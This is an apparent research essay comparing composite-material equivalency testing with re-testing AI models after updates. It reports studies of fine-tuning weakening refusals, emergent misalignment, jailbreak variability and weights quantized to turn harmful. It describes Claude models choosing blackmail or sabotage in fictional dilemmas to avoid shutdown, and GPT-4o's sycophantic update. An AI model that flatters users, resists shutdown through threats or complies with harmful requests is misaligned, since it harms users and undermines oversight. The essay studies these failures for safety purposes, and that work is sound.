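Suppose engineers would accept a 5% loss in the example above, and treat the baseline mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 6.75 as known. To show with 95% confidence that the true mean is above 95, eight coupons need an average of about 98.9:

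95 + 1.645 × 6.75/√8 = 98.9

The factor 1.645 leaves 5% of a normal distribution above it, so a material that has lost exactly 5% now passes 5% of the time, compared with about 40% under the standard equivalency test. But an unchanged material also fails about a third of the time, because eight coupons are too few to show that it is good enough. With 20 coupons, the required average falls to about 97.5 and an unchanged material passes 95% of the time, so more testing now helps a fabricator whose material has not changed.

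Someone has to choose the margin for a margin test and justify 5% instead of 3% or 8%, based on what the part does. The standard test does not require this decision at the design stage, but engineers then have to make it after a failure, when everyone involved knows what rejecting the material would cost.

The standard test has a reasonable defense. Clarkson accepts that new samples must be compared with the qualification sample when the allowables come from that sample alone, because those allowables describe one factory's output. A generous margin could pass a material that no longer supports them. The test is also stricter than its result for one property suggests. If a process fault lowered five independent strengths by one standard deviation each, the chance of passing all five at the first attempt would be about 1 in 7,000. Real properties are not independent, so the chance would be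 higher, but the test would still be unlikely to miss a general deterioration.

The statistical comparison is also only one of several checks, so eight coupons can be a sensible number when engineers already have good reason to think a change is harmless, even though they would be poor evidence on their own.

### Nine fabricators with the same prepreg

Clarkson's report also contains the best evidence of how the standard test performs. NCAMP had qualified Hexcel 8552/IM7, a carbon-fiber tape, with panels made at Cessna. Nine other fabricators then made panels from one of the tape batches used in the qualification. NCAMP waited until it had all the panels, then tested them during the same period, with the same machine and operator as far as possible. These conditions were close to ideal for passing, and seven of the nine fabricators also used the standard cure cycle.

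None of the nine fabricators passed every test. Their pass rates ranged from 40% to 89% and averaged 67%, whereas identical materials should average 95%. Fabricators that worked with two related Hexcel materials did only slightly better, and the lowest rate for any material was 39%. Each fabricator had 34 to 36 comparisons of strength and stiffness, so one or two failures would have meant little. The worst fabricator failed 21 of 35. The two best failed four each, which could have been bad luck, since about one identical material in ten would do as badly.

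The different cure cycles do not explain the pattern. Of the two fabricators that used a non-standard cycle, one was among the best and the other passed about half its tests. The two with the lowest pass rates both used the standard cycle.

Clarkson attributes this to the baseline having come from a single factory. Its standard deviation reflects the variation within that factory but not the differences between factories, which nobody had measured before NCAMP built its database. If factories that follow the same specification normally differ by a few percent, a test that allows only for variation within one factory will reject many of them.

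Uncertainty about the baseline probably adds to the problem, because the multipliers treat the baseline mean as exact. If that mean comes from 18 coupons, its sampling error raises an unchanged material's chance of failing on the mean from 2.7% to about 5.5%. That increase is too small to explain pass rates of 40% or 50%.

Clarkson proposes a "generic" method that builds the differences between factories into the baseline. Each combination of factory and batch supplies one set of average strengths, x. The method combines these sets into an overall average, M, and a matrix, Σ, that records how much the properties vary and which of them rise and fall together. A new factory is acceptable if:

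(x − M)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − M) ≤ c

The left side measures how unusual the factory's results are, given the normal variation among factories. The constant c sets the boundary of an acceptance region that should include at least 90% of factories. Each property must also pass a check on its scatter. Clarkson then draws a larger region around this one, so that a factory whose true averages lie outside the larger region has less than a 5% chance of being accepted. The allowables come from the weakest point of the larger region.

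In the tape data, 36.5% of the strength comparisons failed against the original baseline. The figure fell to 15.1% when Clarkson pooled the data from all the factories, and to 2.4% with the generic method. But these methods also lower the allowables. For one compression test at room temperature, the B-basis value fell from 84.4 to 73.7 ksi, and the lowest acceptable mean fell from 90.7 to 76.1 ksi. Every user would have to design for the lower strength, including those whose factories match the original.

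One fabricator's results show that the standard test's strictness was at least partly justified. The fabricator's coupons averaged 79.4 ksi in that compression test, so even the average was below the original B-basis value. An aircraft designed with the original value would have depended on strength that this fabricator's material did not have. The generic method classed the fabricator as "acceptable but not equivalent" for compression, which is safe only because the generic allowable is so much lower.

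The generic method had not yet been approved for the industry's composites handbook when Clarkson wrote, and NCAMP's reports from 2019 and 2025 use the standard test.

### Three equivalency reports

NCAMP publishes some equivalency results. Three of its reports, on different materials and changes, range from a clear failure to a complete pass. All three use an α of 5% and the modified CV. NCAMP measures a failure by the percentage by which the result missed its limit, not by its distance from the baseline mean. On NCAMP's scale, a strength failure of up to 5% is mild, one of 10% to 15% is moderate, and one above 25% is extreme.

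| Report | Material and program | Comparisons | Failures | Largest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCAMP (2019), March | Carbon fabric with a different cure cycle | 40 | 10 | 8.6% |
| NCAMP (2019), December | Carbon fabric panels for an FAA repair study | 39 | 2 | 2.2% |
| Chavez-Salas | Glass fabric with a different bagging arrangement | 23 | 0 | None |

The changed cure cycle in the March report lowered some of the material's properties and raised others. The worst result was for tension along the main direction of the fabric under hot, wet conditions, where mean strength fell from 128.7 to 112.8 ksi. Compression strength across the fabric rose by more than 20% under similar conditions. The material failed ten of the 40 tests, five of them because its stiffness was too high. An identical material would fail ten or more only about 0.002% of the time, so chance is not a credible explanation.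 Another eight comparisons had too few coupons to count, and four of those failed as well.

NCAMP gives no physical cause for these results, so it is difficult to judge whether the loss in tension would grow if the cure drifted further. An engineer might still accept the material for a part that carries little tension in hot, wet conditions, but would have good reason to refuse it for a part that carries more, even though NCAMP rates an 8.6% failure as only "mild to moderate".

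The two failures out of 39 in the December report are what chance would produce, since an identical material would do at least as badly 59% of the time. But both failures were for shear under hot, wet conditions, and the measurements may well have come from the same coupons. Shear strength under those conditions was 6.3% below the baseline, so a small real loss in that one property is at least as plausible as two independent chance failures. The number of failures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

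The glass fabric passed all 23 comparisons, two of them only because of the modified CV. But these comparisons covered only properties whose baseline NCAMP still trusted. Chavez-Salas left out the original shear results because the supplier's historical data indicated that they were not reproducible. NCAMP sensibly tested shear by another method instead and calculated new allowables from the results.

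The new glass panels were also 22% to 29% stronger than the old ones in tension across the fabric. They passed because an increase in strength doesn't count as a failure. "Equivalent" therefore means that engineers found no unacceptable loss of strength and no large change in stiffness, not that the two materials are the same. An unexplained gain deserves some attention because it may come from a change in the material or in how the laboratory tests it. Tomblin and colleagues warn that a more skillful laboratory can hide a real loss of strength, and a less skillful one can make a good material fail.

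### What happens after a failure

NCAMP reports the number, size and pattern of the failures and leaves the aircraft manufacturer or the certifying agency to decide whether the material is equivalent overall, because the answer depends on the aircraft part. The three reports do not record those decisions, so they show that the changed cure cycle failed ten tests but not whether anyone went on to use it.

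According to Tomblin and colleagues, a fabricator that fails the equivalency test may repeat only the tests for the properties that failed, but they recommend repeating the whole program if more than half fail. If the second round is also unsatisfactory, a third round can add the remaining test conditions. The accumulated results, including those from the failed rounds, can then become the start of a new qualification, provided each round used a different batch. This gives the fabricator allowables for the material it actually makes.

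None of these reports gives a pass rate across all NCAMP programs. An average of the results NCAMP publishes would be a poor guide to those it keeps confidential, which may differ. Any pass rate would also depend on how a pass is defined. All nine tape fabricators failed under a rule that every property must pass, yet a manufacturer might reasonably have accepted several of them.

The reports do not track how the materials perform in service. To show that the test predicts safety, someone would have to compare the later performance of parts from fabricators that passed easily, passed narrowly, or failed but were accepted anyway. Even a good service record would be hard to credit to the equivalency test, because manufacturers also test larger structures, inspect their parts, and design with safety margins.

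NCAMP's data show that a fixed baseline and preset limits can reveal differences between factories working to the same specification, but not how many missed differences later caused trouble or how many rejected materials would have performed well. Anyone applying the scheme to another technology would have to collect that evidence separately.

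## Experiments on how fine-tuning, patching and retraining change AI behavior

An equivalency program can be small because engineers assume that a small change in how they make a material causes a small change in the material. A reduced re-qualification of an AI model would need the same assumption. AI researchers can test this assumption more directly than composites engineers can, because they can copy a model exactly, change one thing about its training, and give both versions the same prompts.

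### Ordinary fine-tuning and refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether a chat model still declines harmful requests after a customer fine-tunes it for an unrelated purpose. They fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

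After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of replies graded 5 for harmfulness rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the harm. Adding 250 examples of safe refusals to Alpaca cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning drew harmful replies more often than other requests, so a short retest on other categories would have understated the change.

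Chance might have exaggerated these results, because training involves random choices. A number called the seed fixes those choices, including the order of the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tunes, each with a different seed, for every pairing of model and dataset. Harmfulness rose substantially in every pairing, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed.

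Some ordinary data does much less harm. *DataShield* (2026) ranked harmless training examples by expected damage to safety, then fine-tuned models on the 1,000 riskiest or the 1,000 least risky. On harmful prompts, the models trained on the least risky examples gave nearly the same probabilities to each next piece of text as the original. This is good evidence that an update can leave safety behavior nearly intact, although close average probabilities do not guarantee the same number of refusals.

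### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Weakened refusals are easy to test for, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues described a change that few developers would have thought to look for. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code without warning the user. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behavior that conflicts with what the developer intends.

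*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments that narrow down the cause. One control model was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the requests were changed to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so neither programming data alone nor insecure code alone was responsible. A change record that listed only the answers would have been identical for a dataset that caused the problem and one that apparently did not.

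The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misaligned model gave bad answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how far the problem spreads, though no fixed list represents everything users will ask.

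Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on secure and insecure code, usually with two seeds, and compared the results on 240 prompts. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three models did so with one seed, and seven with neither. The effect was generally larger in bigger models, but most of that correlation came from the models with more than 200 billion weights.

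A test that finds no significant difference does not show that a model is unchanged. With one seed, a base version of DeepSeek scored 1.34 points worse on the 10-point scale, which was not statistically significant, while Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 points worse, which was significant. The standard equivalency test for composites has the same weakness, and so does the remedy that Schreiber and Goldstein recommend, which is to stop training early. They looked for the last point in training at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. On average, the models had learned 93% of the programming task by then. Stopping early is probably useful, but a margin test would still be needed to show that the remaining harm is tolerably small.

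The subject of the training matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models in that experiment became misaligned on their benchmark, and stopping training early could not prevent this while keeping 90% of the task performance. In the programming experiment, of the 15 combinations of model and seed that became misaligned or less truthful, only five became both. A developer that repeated only the misalignment test or only the truthfulness test would have missed some of the changes.

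### Failures that appear only with the right prompt

A fine-tuned model can pass the original questions and still fail on slight variations. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the original questions less than 0.4% of the time. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as Python code. With this prompt and 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time.

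They also revisited the control model that had learned insecure code for legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 trained this way still looked harmless on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the teaching requests in its training data. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. The original control result therefore held for the prompts Betley and colleagues used, but not for all prompts and models.

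These results count against a reduced test program that reuses the baseline's prompts, because an update can cause new failures on prompts that resemble its own training data. Testers would also need prompts of that kind. Such prompts would have caught the failures here, but only the researchers' knowledge of the data would have made it possible to write them, and a customer who cannot see the data lacks that knowledge.

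### Causes, early detection and reversal

If a narrow change causes broad misbehavior through a few identifiable parts of the model, developers might be able to check those parts after each update. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one.

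Ten features had strong effects. The strongest was normally active on text by toxic or morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. These results are stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters during their original training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. This would explain why the damage spreads to other topics, since a character who gives bad advice about cars may also give bad advice about money.

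In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had behaved well, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rates back nearly to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that researchers can identify the relevant internal patterns before any harmful fine-tuning, so a developer could prepare the re-qualification check along with the baseline.

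The internal check was sometimes more sensitive than the behavioral one. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the data, activity in the toxic-character feature rose substantially at 5%, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But they were looking for a known failure after a short round of fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether the method would find an unfamiliar failure after a long update.

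To reverse the misalignment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the affected GPT-4o model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to about 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehavior did not fully return to their original levels, even after longer training.

Two later results give more reason for caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment and even to protect it against further risky training. But the researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. The experiment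 used only one model and eight test questions, so it cannot show that all reported repairs are artifacts, but it shows how a superficial property of the training data can make a model appear repaired.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to correct the misalignment in GPT-4o with a much larger set of 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model then passed the standard questions almost perfectly. With the Python formatting prompt, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. Most of the misalignment was gone, but at that rate a service with a million such conversations would still produce several thousand misaligned answers.

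### Patches that fix the test

A developer can patch a known fault by training the model on cases like the ones that revealed it. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional workplace dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, compares several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. Its main tests give the model a tempting chance to misbehave, for example by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down.

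Researchers first generated about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the tests, with the assistant resisting the temptation to misbehave. Training on these reduced the average misbehavior rate on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the answers so that the assistant also discussed its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. The patch worked on the tests, but misbehavior did not fall on a separate automated audit that covered other situations.

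Another dataset was much less like the tests. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant explains what to do and why. Training on this dataset matched the best results on the original tests with about 1/28 as much data. Although the test scores were almost the same, the model trained on this dataset did better on the separate audit. Once a developer has trained a model on examples similar to a test, a good score mostly shows that the training worked on that kind of example, so the developer needs tests that weren't used to design the patch.

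Kutasov and colleagues also found improvements that lasted. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The models kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its behavior. This is encouraging, but the later training also rewarded harmless behavior, so it is less clear whether the advantage would survive training that rewarded something else, such as finishing programming tasks by any means. The experiments also used Anthropic's own tests, mainly on its small and medium-sized models.

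The same patch can have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave identical alignment fine-tuning to two models, each trained earlier on documents describing a different set of values. The models ended up with different values. A record of the last training step is therefore not enough to predict its effect, much as a cure cycle means little without the prepreg specification.

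*HyperSafe* (2026) proposes reducing the need for retesting with a network that produces a small safety add-on for each fine-tuned version of a model. On versions not used to train it, the network reduced harmful replies to zero on one set of harmful requests and below 0.8% on another, while the models kept their task accuracy. Its developers conclude that practitioners can release a fine-tuned model without repeating the alignment training. The results are good evidence about direct harmful requests but do not show whether the models misbehave on innocent ones. Rao and colleagues found little sign of emergent misalignment on a standard set of harmful requests, even in models that gave malicious answers to ordinary questions.

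### Retraining from the same recipe

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a comparison of several batches of prepreg for AI safety behavior. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. The researchers started with models of about a billion weights, which another group had trained on 25 datasets using three seeds for each. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time, to produce 150 models. They then collected 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

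They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models had the same pattern of weak and strong points.

| What differs between the two models | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the order of examples in the later safety training | 0.984 |
| A new run of the original training, with the same data and seed | 0.844 |
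| A new run with the same data and a new seed | 0.811 |
| A new run with different data | 0.779 |

Repeating the training changed the pattern of failures almost as much as training on different data. Reusing the same random seed did little to prevent this, because graphics processors carry out some calculations in a slightly unpredictable order and the tiny differences grow over a long run. The same-seed result comes from repeats of a single model, so it is less certain than the others. The most effective of 91 jailbreak methods against one model was also the most effective against the other model in only 27% of pairs when the original training was repeated, compared with 67% when only the safety training was repeated.

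The data had more influence on how often a model failed overall, accounting for about 49% of the variation in average failure rates. The original training run accounted for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. A single model's average typically differed from the average for its dataset by 3.44 percentage points. If these deviations are independent and roughly normal, two models retrained from the same recipe would differ by more than 9.5 points about 5% of the time. A developer that allowed a retrained model to be only 2 or 3 points worse would often reject a model made exactly to the recipe.

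Most developers could not do this calculation for their own large models, because they have only one full training run, which in composites terms is one batch. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment with ten 7-billion-weight models in which each run took about 15,000 hours of processor time, and training far larger models would take far more.

The main reason to doubt that these results apply to commercial models is that commercial models are larger. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models from different runs throughout training. Late in training, predictions became more alike again across runs of the larger models, but not across runs of the smallest. Large commercial models may therefore vary less from run to run than the models Chang and colleagues studied. But predictions converged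 faster and more reliably for common words than for rare ones, so agreement on average text may be a poor guide to agreement on unusual prompts such as jailbreaks.

Fine-tuning a larger model can also give variable results. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-weight model three times and found more variation between seeds than from any change they made to the data or recipe. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 percentage points, although with only three runs it could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. All three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length, but the share of replies that lacked the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Variation in one behavior therefore seems to be a poor guide to variation in another, so a developer would have to measure it separately for each, as engineers do for tension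 and compression.

Testing only a few seeds can also miss the worst case. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of GPT-4.1 on data that could give the model an unwanted persona, with an instruction meant to suppress it. Under one innocuous system prompt, some copies never adopted the persona and others adopted it in 90% of replies, although only the seed differed.

### Lower numerical precision

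Rounding a model's weights (quantization) can change its safety behavior even though it involves no new training data, and the effects vary. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reviews earlier audits in which quantization made refusals stronger in some models and weaker in others, depending also on the method. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes similarly mixed results and mentions cases in which moderate compression to 4 bits per weight preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness.

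A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* describes an experiment in which quantized models kept their accuracy while some right answers became wrong and some wrong ones became right. Similarly, a model that declines 98 of 100 harmful requests both before and after quantization may have started to answer two that it used to decline. Comparing the two versions' answers prompt by prompt would reveal this.

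Other work in the same review found that small random changes to the weights leave a model's average safety intact, which supports treating some serving changes as minor. The exception is sabotage, because an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it. This risk is lower for a developer that quantizes its own model than for a customer who downloads one from an unknown source.

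### Whether any measurement predicts the change

The FAA's levels of change work because engineers can often judge from a description of a change how much testing it needs. For AI, the amount of training data and the amount of computation are poor guides. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, and the share of its replies given the worst harmfulness grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning on the entire Alpaca dataset did far less damage. Betley and colleagues' secure-code and insecure-code datasets contained the same requests and needed about the same amount of training, but only the insecure code caused broad misalignment.

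Progress in training is a better guide to misalignment when the data is fixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that as a model got better at predicting the harmful examples, its misalignment on other questions usually grew. They tried several schedules for the size of the training steps, but none taught the model the examples equally well with much less misalignment. A developer could use this measure of progress to decide when to test during a training run, but not to compare runs on different data.

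*Safety Anchor* (2026) deliberately restored a model's harmful abilities while keeping its internal activity closer to the original than ordinary harmless fine-tuning did. This is strong evidence against relying on distance from the original model to judge whether a change is small. A limit on distance would have passed the dangerous version and rejected the harmless one. The test was adversarial, so distance may still be informative about updates made in good faith, but it isn't safe as the only check.

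The direction of a change predicts loss of safety better than its size does. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) scores how much an update overlaps with the weights that matter most for safety. When researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the score separated the dangerous datasets from the safer ones, even when the dangerous data had no obvious connection to harm. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) similarly links loss of safety to gradual weight drift in particular harmful directions, and uses this to score individual training examples. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), the prompts whose internal representations moved furthest from a "safe" direction also lost the most safety. The movements in individual layers were large but partly canceled each other out, which helps explain why total movement can be misleading.

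However, Rao and colleagues found that one internal signal, sudden turns in the direction in which training moved the weights, did not consistently match the model's behavior. Earlier work had linked these turns to the onset of misalignment.

Researchers can also predict which prompts a harmful update will affect most. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that 12 models were more misaligned on prompts that each model, before the harmful training, had represented internally as similar to the training data. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's internal activity to predict a fine-tuned model's score on each question, but explained only 20% to 50% of the variation. Developers could use such predictions to choose test prompts, which would help with the hidden failures that Dubiński and colleagues found. But the predictions only cover where harmful training has the most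 effect, so they can't show whether a new update is harmful.

These measures are good enough to rank updates by risk and to direct testing toward likely weak points. Using one to exempt an update from testing would require stronger evidence. Researchers would have to set a threshold in advance, apply it to kinds of update not used to develop the measure, and count how many harmful updates fell below it. They would also need to repeat the count on the large models that companies release, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that smaller models often show no emergent misalignment.

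## Updates to deployed AI systems that changed behavior unexpectedly

Controlled experiments rarely use the exact systems that companies sell. The best evidence about those systems comes from developers, who sometimes publish an account after an update goes wrong. In most of these cases, staff had tested and approved the update, so the accounts show what an ordinary release process can miss.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

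On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

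The update combined several training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

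Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experts talked to the model, and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions with real users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

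Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems. Managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers, and they released the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

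The A/B test was poor evidence on this point. OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had trained the updated model to get good feedback of the same kind. A model that flatters people would probably do well on such a test, just as Anthropic's models did well on dilemmas that resembled their training data.

Repeating every test from the previous version would not have helped either, because none of them measured sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section on it. In composites terms, the specification named a property but set no limit for it and required no test.

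OpenAI watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was possible because the company had kept that version ready to run. Aircraft manufacturers have no comparable remedy when they discover a bad material in finished wings, so AI developers can reasonably accept somewhat more risk at release than aircraft manufacturers can, at least for reversible harms.

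Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat hallucination (made-up facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression or an indirect measurement. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception evaluations mostly to track progress. It planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. Under the aircraft rules, customers would have received notice of any change above level 0.

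### Three faults in Anthropic's serving stack

In 2024, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 models had become worse since their release. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, that the company loaded an unchanging model file onto identical servers running the same software. He said he could not see where drift could arise.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software around its models that made some answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic ran the models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and offered them to customers directly and through two cloud companies. Each kind of chip needed its own optimizations. Anthropic had what it called strict equivalence standards, which were meant to give users the same quality on every chip.

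The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing software wrongly sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers that the company was preparing for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers made the problem much worse. At the peak, during one hour on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The routing also tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so some users received a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

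The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. From August 25, it occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear. Answers to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters partway through, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was harder to find. It arose where the software picks the next token (a word or part of a word) at random from the most probable ones. On the TPUs, some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers. They could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers noticed a case of this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

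In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for some model configurations and some numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could even depend on whether debugging tools were switched on. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Opus 3, one of the Claude 3 models whose stability Clinton had defended.

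Anthropic normally checked such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and measures of speed. Engineers also tried the system by hand and released changes to a small group of users first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token mid-task may not change the final score. The company also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance from run to run.

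An average score would hardly have moved at first. Suppose misrouting raised the error rate on affected requests by 20 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate would rise by 0.16 points, which few evaluations could detect. With 16% misrouted, it would rise by 3.2 points. An evaluation that bypassed the live routing system would show no change, no matter how many requests were misrouted.

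Users noticed the problems first, but their complaints were hard to interpret. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules limited access to conversations that users had not reported, so engineers often could not examine the bad answers. Anthropic later thanked users on its status page for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs (*Model output quality*, 2025). The first fault lasted a month before Anthropic deployed a fix, whereas OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic model within days, probably in large part because OpenAI's update changed the model for everyone at once.

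Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It added a check for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, which corresponds to batch acceptance of incoming prepreg.

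The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. He thought Anthropic was relying too heavily on evaluations of the whole model. His criticism is persuasive for the third fault, because a test could have compared the approximate method directly with an exact one. However, the test would have needed to cover many combinations of conditions, because the method failed only in some of them.

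### Changes to the product around the model

Unit tests did not prevent another episode at Anthropic in spring 2026, when Claude Code users again complained that the model had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company accepted that tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7. The disagreement was about how much quality to give up for speed, which more testing would not have settled.

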